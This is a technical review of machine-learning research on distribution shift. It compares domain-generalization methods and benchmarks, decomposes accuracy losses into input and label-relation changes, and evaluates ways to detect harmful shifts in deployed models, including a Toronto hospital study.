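Researchers often tested new methods with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

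They also compared three ways of choosing the settings: using held-out data from the training environments, leaving out one training environment at a time, and using data from the test environment. The last is not a fair test, but it indicates what a method could do with ideal settings.

| Data used to choose settings | Average of seven datasets: ordinary / invariant / worst-group | Coloured digits: ordinary / invariant / worst-group |
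|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 / 66.0 / 65.5 | 52.0 / 51.8 / 52.0 |
| One training environment left out | 63.8 / 62.9 / 61.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 / 32.2 |
| Test environment | 68.9 / 69.2 / 68.4 | 58.5 / 70.2 / 61.2 |

No method's average accuracy beat that of ordinary training by more than one percentage point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where they made this comparison. They attribute these results to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and altered colours. They add that these techniques might also help other methods.

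On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using test data. This is likely because models that use colour do best on data from the training environments, so choosing settings by performance on that data selects against invariant models. Developers don't have test data when they choose settings, so this is a serious practical weakness even if the objective is right.

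Newer results have not settled which methods help. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes many of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent testing. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that recent methods build on models trained on huge web datasets, so it is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved.

Much larger gains appear when a benchmark contains a strong misleading correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), a worst-case method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, 49.5 on photographs of celebrities, and 6.6 on coloured digits. But it also used a few unlabelled deployment inputs, which the methods in the larger comparison did not have.

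### Causal features and all features

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared training methods, while Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the choice of features in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to pick features that almost certainly cause the label, and a larger set that arguably do. For diabetes, for example, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 as arguably causal, including obesity and diet.

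The researchers trained about 42,000 models and chose the best ones using data from the training environments. The advantage of using all the features, described in the previous section, held in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common label. The accuracy of models with only causal features did not hold up better in new environments either, and in seven tasks it fell significantly more than the accuracy of the models with all features.

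In the eight tasks that had enough environments, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. The clearest exception to the general pattern was the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Removing the skill being tested from the model's inputs improved accuracy in new environments, although that skill is obviously a cause of the answer.

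Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees the lowest worst-case error when the features include every direct cause of the label and the way those causes produce the label never changes. They doubt that real datasets meet those conditions. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features, including birthplace and race in the income-prediction task, had the most unstable relations with the label, while many non-causal features had stable ones. They conclude that the original researchers misclassified some features or that important common causes were missing. Either is plausible, but a developer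 choosing causal features would face the same problems.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with

y = ax + s b·r + noise,

where they call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones. With s = 1 in both training and test data, using all features worked better. When s changed to −1 in the test data, using only x worked better. Read as a mechanism, however, the equation makes r a cause of y as well, so the simulation is really about stable and unstable features. It also gives an idea of how large the change must be. If r is a single feature with variance 1 and is independent of x, the extra squared error is s²b² without r and (1 − s)²b² with it. Leaving r out is better only if s falls below one half.

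### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing unstable correlations, because those correlations don't change in a harmful way between training and test data. According to an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark can show this benefit only if the correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise, much as s must fall below one half in the simulation.

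Salaudeen and colleagues propose checking a benchmark by comparing many models' accuracy in the training and test environments. On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If a benchmark contained a harmful change in an unstable correlation, that pattern should disappear, because relying on the correlation would raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy. On the coloured digits, for example, ordinary training had the highest accuracy in the training environments and by far the lowest in the test environment. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined showed accuracy on the line.

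This explains why methods built for such changes gain little on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the changes are common in practice. Many of the benchmarks come from real differences between places or populations, so their results may also mean that harmful reversals are fairly rare. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for datasets that span natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, which would help establish how common these reversals are.

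Averages can also hide reversals that affect only some cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some containing over half of the test set. A deliberate search will tend to find some examples like this, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as a product of the search. A hospital would want to know if its patients resembled one of these groups.

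### What adapting to many shifts requires

Causal features may do poorly on benchmarks, but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt well to a large enough range of shifts. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, such as a prediction, that does not affect the environment. The result applies only when the best decision depends on the environment's distribution. The shifts it covers are "local interventions" and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2.

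Richens and Everitt proved that, except in finely tuned cases, knowing the agent's best decisions under every such shift is enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the agent's success. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the loss from those decisions when that loss is small. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these shifts.

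The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient has flu, and someone gives flu to a random share p of patients. If 10% of the others have flu anyway, the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when

p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5,

which happens at p = 4/9. An observer who sees the guess change at 4/9 can therefore calculate the 10%. If forcing patients to have a fever leaves that point unchanged, fever does not cause flu.

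The theorem applies to an agent that responds to each shift and, in the idealised setting, knows which shift has occurred. A fixed predictor trained to be stable does not respond to shifts. The theorem also requires good decisions under every local intervention, which is far more than the handful of environments in any benchmark. It proves that the agent's decisions contain the causal information, but it does not show how the agent stores it.

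Arjovsky and colleagues explain invariance with an example that also shows how all these results can hold. A cause x₁ produces y, which produces x₂. Suppose x₁ and the noise in y both have variance 15, and the noise in x₂ has variance 1 in training. A predictor trained in the ordinary way then relies mostly on x₂, while an invariant predictor uses only x₁. The table gives the mean squared errors of both as the noise in x₂ grows, and of a third predictor that adjusts its coefficients to the new noise.

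| Noise variance in x₂ | Ordinary | Invariant | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.94 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 15 | 15 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 88 | 15 | 13 |

Most benchmarks seem to contain shifts like those near the top of the table, where ordinary training does best. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors matters for shifts like those near the bottom. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns adjusted predictors, which do at least as well as the others in every row, but adjusting them requires knowing that x₂ is an effect of y. If x₂ were a cause of y, greater variation in x₂ would be a covariate shift, and the predictor should stay the same.

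## Measuring which shifts lower accuracy in practice

Whether a stable predictor is worth its drawbacks depends on which shifts lower accuracy in real data. A developer can measure this with some labelled deployment examples, which may be too few to train a model but enough to evaluate one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method for this called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It splits a model's extra loss in deployment into parts due to changes in the inputs and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

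### Splitting the extra loss

To measure the effect of a change in P(y|x), one would like to keep the inputs fixed and compare the model's loss on training cases with its loss on deployment cases. That only works where the two sets of inputs overlap. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a "shared distribution",

s(x) ∝ P_training(x) P_deployment(x) / [P_training(x) + P_deployment(x)],

which is high only where both distributions are high.

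Let r_training(x) be the model's average loss on training cases with input x, let r_deployment(x) be the same for deployment cases, and let E_s be an average over the shared distribution. Then R_deployment − R_training is the sum of three terms:

1. E_s[r_training] − R_training
2. E_s[r_deployment − r_training]
3. R_deployment − E_s[r_deployment]

The first term measures the effect of moving the inputs from the training distribution to the shared one. The second measures the effect of switching from the training P(y|x) to the deployment P(y|x) while the input distribution stays fixed. The third measures the effect of moving the inputs from the shared distribution to the deployment one.

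Suppose a model predicts whether people have jobs, and people under 25 make up 80% of the training data and 20% of the deployment data. The model is wrong about 10% of them in both settings. It is wrong about 30% of older people in training and 40% in deployment. The shared distribution gives the two age groups equal weight.

| Inputs | P(y given x) | Share under 25 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
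| Training | Training | 80% | 14% |
| Shared | Training | 50% | 20% |
| Shared | Deployment | 50% | 25% |
| Deployment | Deployment | 20% | 34% |

The error rises by 20 points, and the three terms are 6, 5 and 9 points.

Real inputs have too many variables to calculate s(x) directly, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell the training and deployment samples apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, a training example with that input gets a weight of p and a deployment example gets 1 − p. In the example, p is 0.2 for young people and 0.8 for older ones, so each age group makes up half the total weight in both samples. Inputs that are common in both samples get the most total weight. The weights can't exceed 1, so they vary less than importance weights, but the estimates still become unreliable if the samples barely overlap.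 Cai and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for the three terms.

The split depends on which inputs are used to compare P(y|x) between training and deployment. If P(y|x) had stayed the same, the deployment error in the example would have been 26%, so one could also attribute 8 points to the change in P(y|x). DISDE attributes only 5 points to it and counts the other 3 in the third term. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable formulas for the shared distribution lead to similar qualitative conclusions, so those conclusions deserve more trust than the exact percentages.

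### A remedy for each term

| Large term | What it suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Deployment has more of the familiar cases that the model finds hard | Reweight the training data |
| Second | The same inputs now call for different predictions | Add missing inputs, or collect new labels |
| Third | Deployment has cases that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label more of those cases |

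Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data from 2018, again predicting employment. A model trained in West Virginia predicted correctly for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to the second term, which suggests that the inputs lacked something that affects employment and differs between the states. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland are more educated on average. When they added it and retrained the model on data from West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

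They also built two training sets with too many young people. The first contained nobody over 25, and the model trained on it was correct for 66% of the general population. The third term was the largest, and age best distinguished the two samples. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The second training set included people of all ages. Here the first term was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

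Cai and colleagues created these problems themselves, so they knew the right answers. In practice, a developer can infer from a large second term that the relation has changed, but not which variable is missing or whether adding one variable would be enough.

### Why aligning satellite images did not help

DISDE can also explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a model that classifies land use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013, while the deployment images date from 2016 or later and cover a different mix of world regions. Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which learns features that look alike in training and deployment, was no more accurate on the deployment images than ordinary training.

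The researchers applied the decomposition to each network's own features instead of the raw images. For the ordinary network, most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in how common different features were. DANN reduced that part, as it was designed to, but the part caused by changes in the relation between features and labels grew much larger. DANN had apparently given similar features to images that needed different labels when it matched the features of the two sets of images, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with points on a line.

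### Large drops in census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses DISDE to measure which kind of shift lowers accuracy more in tabular data. Its benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets. Three come from the US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are for predicting whether a taxi ride will last over half an hour and whether a road accident is severe. The researchers trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly using training data from one place and test data from another.

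They first checked some benchmarks that other researchers had already used, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. For each one they calculated the "relative regret", the percentage by which the old model's error exceeds that of the best model trained on the new group. If the old model is wrong 30% of the time and the best new one 20%, the regret is 50%. Unlike DISDE's second term, this separates an outdated model from a problem that has become harder. The regret was small in all five comparisons, so the old model was nearly as good as a new one. Such benchmarks are poor tests of methods that protect against changes in P(y|x).

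In WhyShift itself, changes in P(y|x) caused most of the large drops in accuracy. Accuracy dropped by over 8 points in 169 pairs of places, and in its introduction WhyShift attributes the drop primarily to such changes in 80% of these pairs. In its results section, it reports that these changes caused over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% of the drop in 70.2%. The paper does not explain how the 80% relates to the other two figures.

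The number of pairs is also unclear. Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of 169 possible pairs in its seven main settings, and one of those had a drop of only 6.4 points. An August 2025 revision, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 172 pairs, eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It again finds that changes in P(y|x) are the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

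Changes in P(y|x) account for most of the large drops in these datasets. This doesn't show that they cause four-fifths of all accuracy loss from dataset shift, because the researchers selected pairs with large drops and the data cover only economics and traffic.

### When better models stay better

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, among several models, the one that does best on held-out training data is usually also the best choice for deployment. This held for a wide range of models and shifts, including new versions of two standard collections of photographs, satellite images, and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. When they plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy afterward, the points lay close to a straight line, even where every model lost accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues used this pattern to check benchmarks.

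Liu and colleagues drew the same plot for each of their seven main shifts. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in deployment accuracy that a straight line accounts for, and "concept shift" means a change in P(y|x).

| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
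| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by drawing 80% of the training data from the younger group and reversing the proportions in deployment. Accuracy drops slightly more under this shift than from California to Puerto Rico, but a model that captures the relation between inputs and income more accurately still tends to do better for both younger and older Californians. In Puerto Rico that relation is different, so a closer fit to the California data is only weak evidence that a model will do better there.

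The last two columns are only loosely related. The taxi shift comes entirely from a change in P(y|x), but it has a higher R² than the accident shift, which is 60% due to such a change. A new relation between x and y can resemble the old one closely enough that many of the same models do well. The table supports only the weaker rule that the line is a good guide when changes in the inputs dominate and unreliable otherwise.

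Even a perfect line only helps a developer choose a model. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-line* that the developer still needs deployment labels to locate the line and so find out how accurate the chosen model will be.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on TableShift's 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, which come from finance, education, health and public policy. They found a clear linear relationship between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the new one in tabular data too, with a correlation of 0.81 across all the tasks and methods.

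This is consistent with WhyShift, because Gardner and colleagues pooled the tasks, while Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift. Suppose the shift lowers every model's accuracy from around 90% to around 85% on an easy task, and from around 65% to around 60% on a hard task. The pooled points will lie near a line even if the best model on each task before the shift is the worst after it, so a developer choosing a model for one task needs the separate lines.

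In TableShift, the best tuned tree model lost 34.5 points when predicting whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly, but only 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region of the United States. WhyShift's drop for income prediction in Puerto Rico was much larger, at 10.3 points, so where a model is deployed can evidently matter more than what it predicts. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so TableShift can't show how often a shift is harmless.

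They also found that the drop was larger when label frequencies changed more. Together with accuracy on the training distribution, the change in label frequencies accounted for 99% of the variation in deployment accuracy. This does not establish that prior shift caused the drop, because P(y) also changes when P(x) or P(y|x) does, as in the banquet example. The result also comes from only 15 shifts. The methods designed for changing label frequencies did not remove the relationship.

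No method consistently beat ordinary tree models and simple neural networks. Some robust methods had smaller drops in accuracy, but partly because they were less accurate to begin with. A smaller drop alone is not a reason to prefer a model, since one that falls from 75% to 72% is still less accurate in deployment than one that falls from 85% to 78%. Liu and colleagues found that tree models were among the most accurate in deployment in six of their seven settings, although these models lost about as much accuracy as others did.

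### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suggest that tables behave differently from photographs because tables can omit factors that affect the label. A person usually labels a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains whatever determined the label, and the same picture would normally get the same label in another country. The income dataset describes each worker with nine variables, but two workers who match on all nine can have very different prospects because local wages, the cost of living and politics also affect income. When these differ between places, P(y|x) differs too. Some image tasks have the same problem, for instance when the label comes from a biopsy and the scan shows only part of what the biopsy reveals.

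To find out what was missing in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues looked for the kinds of worker whose income is determined differently in the two places. They weighted both samples towards the shared distribution and trained one model on each. They then used a small decision tree to identify where the models disagreed most, which was among college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education.

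These jobs need good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. The researchers therefore added a census variable for how well each person speaks English. The accuracy drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for every algorithm they tried. None of the robust training methods came close to this improvement.

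The same variable did not significantly help a model that moved from California to South Dakota, although that shift had at first looked similar, with a drop of 9.9 points, 65% of it from a change in P(y|x). The decomposition correctly showed that the relation had changed in both places, but finding the cause took knowledge of each place. Liu and colleagues describe their case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and they had 4,000 labelled examples from each destination.

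Developers who can't find the missing variable can still use this kind of analysis to decide which labels to collect. Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more when the examples came from the group where the two models disagreed than when they were drawn at random.

### What larger models gain

In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong summarizes research on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as showing that larger training sets have made models more robust and special algorithms have not. A bigger and more varied training set leaves fewer inputs that are rare or unseen, which directly reduces DISDE's third term.

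The number of parameters may matter less. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures that change gradually, and found that larger versions of one model, DeiT3, lost less accuracy. But they were also more accurate on ordinary pictures. With that accuracy adjusted for, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed pictures was −0.36, so size gave no extra protection.

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. For a new task, a developer supplies the labelled training data as context, and the model predicts the missing labels without further changes to its parameters. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models on data from WhyShift and TableShift. They recommend it for small datasets with balanced labels and covariate shift. Its performance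 fell substantially when P(y|x) changed, and tree models remained the better general choice.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on three TableShift tasks. They report that every model also did worse after the shift, with AUC falling by between 0.003 and 0.060. Models that did better before the shift generally did better afterwards too.

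Those losses look small next to the 22.6 points of accuracy that the tree model lost on TableShift's task of predicting whether people will repay a home equity loan. But the choice of measure may explain much of the difference. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a pure change in label frequencies leaves it unchanged, and label frequencies differ greatly between the two halves of the loan task. Loza and colleagues did not run tree models alongside the new ones, which would have settled whether the measure or the models explain the difference.

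They also conclude that pretraining on real tables gives no more protection than pretraining on artificial ones. That comparison is weak because they count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data, even though they describe its training data as artificial.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models with eight older methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models were significantly better than all the older methods on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best older method on another 20%. They fell behind on datasets with over 100,000 rows and on those where the test cases came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. After the researchers controlled for size and other dataset properties, predicting for a later period no longer put the foundation models at a significant disadvantage, but predicting for new groups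 still did.

Several of the researchers helped build the foundation models, and four work for a company that develops them, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. However, they prepared the grouped data in a way that put one of the models at a disadvantage. The study also ranks methods without measuring how much accuracy each one lost, so its results can't be used to separate a change in the inputs from a change in P(y|x).

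### What scale leaves

Making a model larger can't supply a variable that is missing from its input. Suppose 80% of Californians with a certain census record earn over $50,000, but only 30% of Puerto Ricans with the same record do. Predicting a high income for this record is wrong for 20% of the Californians and 70% of the Puerto Ricans, while predicting a low income is wrong for 80% of the Californians and 30% of the Puerto Ricans. To do well in both places, a model of any size needs the person's location as an input and must have learned how location changes the prediction.

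A language model may contain information about that difference. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote each census record as text, with phrases of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They tested 261,000 model configurations across 7,650 shifts, covering every move between the 50 states and one further territory or district for each of the three census tasks.

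The researchers counted how often each method came first, leaving out shifts where the best two methods were within one percentage point. Embeddings used without any training on deployment labels came first in 85% of the remaining shifts for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for health insurance. These are large shares for one method out of many, but another method still came first in most of the health insurance shifts. Even this version used some deployment labels, because the researchers chose each model's settings using 32 labelled deployment examples.

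When models trained on embeddings give everyone the same prediction, a plot of their accuracy in two places can mislead. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, used four language models to make embeddings of the income data for five states and Puerto Rico, then trained models on them. Many of the resulting models gave everyone the same prediction. If 60% of people in one place and 80% in another have low incomes, every model that always predicts a low income scores 60% and 80%, so all these models fall on a single point on the plot. A straight line through that point and a cluster of working models can fit very well, so the R² suggests a dependable relationship where there is none. Mattioli and colleagues chose their examples to show the problem, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

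Zeng and colleagues tried two ways to give the model information about the new location. Adding an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy improved scores on the health insurance task by an average of 1.4 percentage points, in models that they also fine-tuned on deployment labels. Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled examples from the new location raised the share of cases in which it ranked first to 86% for both income and moving house, and to 56% for health insurance.

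On the health insurance task, fine-tuning gained an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 shifts but 5.4 points over the worst 500. Fine-tuning therefore helped most where P(y|x) had changed most. With 64 labelled examples, using half for fine-tuning and half for choosing settings worked better on two of the three tasks than using all 64 to choose settings.

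## Telling harmful from harmless shifts after deployment

A developer can decompose a drop in accuracy only after detecting it. After release, the developer often has only inputs and predictions, because labels arrive late or never. The developer can much more easily check whether the inputs have changed, but that doesn't show whether accuracy has dropped. The error stayed the same when the flu clinic began seeing older patients, even though the inputs changed. A new star threshold for positive reviews changed the error with no change in the inputs.

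### Why tests for change raise needless alarms

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the value at which the share of cases below it differs most between training and deployment. With n cases in each sample, the difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

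1.36 √(2/n).

That is 19 percentage points for 100 cases, 1.9 for 10,000 and 0.19 for a million. A busy website would therefore get an alarm for almost any change in its visitors, including changes that don't affect the model's loss.

Images have too many variables for this test to work well directly. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing the number of variables first. The best method overall was running the deployed classifier on both samples and testing the probabilities it gave to each class. This detected 51% of simulated shifts in two collections of small images with 200 deployment images, and 79% with 10,000.

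Some of the shifts the researchers detected were harmless. In one experiment, the training data showed 100 objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the deployment data showed the same objects from the other side. The test flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also flagged a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although both sets supposedly come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference is statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the researchers checked for harm and found none.

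For that check, they trained a domain classifier, labelled the cases it most confidently identified as deployment data, and measured the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels and shows whether the model fails on the most unusual cases, but its overall accuracy may be very different. If P(x) has not changed, the first test raises no alarm, so nobody labels any cases.

### Tracking the loss on a trickle of labels

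Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the loss directly. Their method needs true labels for some deployment cases, though the labels may arrive late. The developer chooses a loss with a fixed maximum, such as the error rate, a tolerable increase, and a limit δ on the probability of a false alarm. The procedure has three steps:

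1. Use held-out training data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error before deployment.
2. Whenever deployment labels arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the model's average error since release.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerable increase.

In one of their simulations, 1,000 held-out examples gave an upper bound on the error about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would go off only if the lower bound on the error after deployment exceeded 17.5%. A model whose true error had risen to 17% would probably never trigger it.

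Ordinary confidence bounds are valid for only one look at the data. A developer who ran a new test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, which give bounds that, with the stated probability, hold at all times simultaneously. As long as the average error stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however often the developer looks. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including one that is still developing, but only if the cases are independent.

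The method was tested on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digits within the image did consistently trigger it, although people would barely notice that change.

Averaging the error since release can delay an alarm. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time for its first 10,000 labelled cases and 30% of the time afterwards. Its average error doesn't pass 17.5% until another 6,000 labels have arrived. One solution is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. False alarms then become inevitable, and the only guarantee is that the first takes at least 1/δ labels on average. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 labels, the developer must set δ to 0.0001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence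 sequences* (2023) gives another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also presents a method intended to shorten the delay while limiting false alarms.

All of this assumes that the labelled cases are representative of the rest. If a bank investigates only the payments its model flags, a new kind of fraud that the model misses will never appear in the tracked loss. Long delays in getting labels also cause problems, since a lender may wait months to learn who has defaulted.

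### Training a second model to disagree

Without labels, a developer can still look for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) does this by training models to disagree, much like the critic that Rosenfeld and Garg used to bound a model's error. In outline:

1. Take a batch of deployment inputs and train a second model to agree with the deployed one on the training data but contradict it on the batch.
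2. Do the same with batches of unseen inputs from the training distribution, to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the deployment batch is unusually high.

Suppose second models usually disagree with the deployed model on 4 to 10 of every 100 familiar inputs, but on 30 of 100 deployment inputs. The training data then evidently allow different answers for many of the deployment inputs. The curves that agreed at 0, 1 and 2 but gave 9 and 15 at 3 are a simple example of this.

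The test can raise needless alarms because it treats an undetermined prediction as a likely error, even though the deployed model may have extrapolated correctly and be right at 3. It can also miss harmful shifts because it assumes covariate shift. If only P(y|x) changes, the deployment batch looks like any other, so disagreement stays normal while the error rises. If the second model is flexible enough to memorise every batch, it can contradict the deployed model everywhere, and the test cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

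### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each prediction. If these probabilities are calibrated, the average probability of the predicted label (the average confidence) equals the accuracy. At the first banquet, guests who said they felt nauseous had an 81.8% chance of being ill, and the others had an 88.9% chance of being well. The average confidence and the accuracy were both 85%.

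At the second banquet, fewer guests say yes, so the same model's average confidence, used as an estimate of its accuracy, rises to 87%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift, but under prior shift the accuracy falls to 81%.

Neural networks are often overconfident even without a shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) therefore uses confidence only to sort cases into probably right and probably wrong. Its method, ATC, works as follows:

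1. Calculate the model's confidence on held-out, labelled training cases.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy.
3. Use the share of deployment inputs above the threshold as the estimate of deployment accuracy.

Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 900 of the 1,000. Perhaps 40 of the cases above the threshold are wrong and 40 of those below it are right, so the mistakes from using the threshold to predict which cases are right cancel out. If 800 of 1,000 deployment inputs are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%. That estimate is correct only if the mistakes still cancel out in deployment, which nobody can check without labels.

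The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. A chest X-ray model that relies on printed marks will be just as confident at a hospital that marks different patients. Changing the star threshold doesn't change the model's confidence on any review, so the estimate stays the same.

### Hospital records from Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested detecting shift without labels on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A neural network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Like the best method in *Failing Loudly*, their detector compared the network's outputs on two sets of patients. They then used the recorded deaths to find out whether the network had become less accurate.

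The detector flagged a move from community hospitals to academic ones, but not the reverse. It also flagged changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital. Performance fell in several groups alongside these changes, including a drop in AUC of 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

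The detector found no shift when it compared data from the whole pandemic with earlier data, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

A hospital also has to decide which performance measure it cares about before it can call a shift harmful, because measures can move in opposite directions. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients die, fell by 0.26.

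The study supports monitoring a model's outputs to decide when to check it further. But it made only about a dozen comparisons, too few to estimate how often an alarm from this monitoring indicates real harm. Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining after each alarm during the pandemic raised the AUC by 0.44 over leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe, because an AUC cannot exceed 1. The unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the study's model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups.

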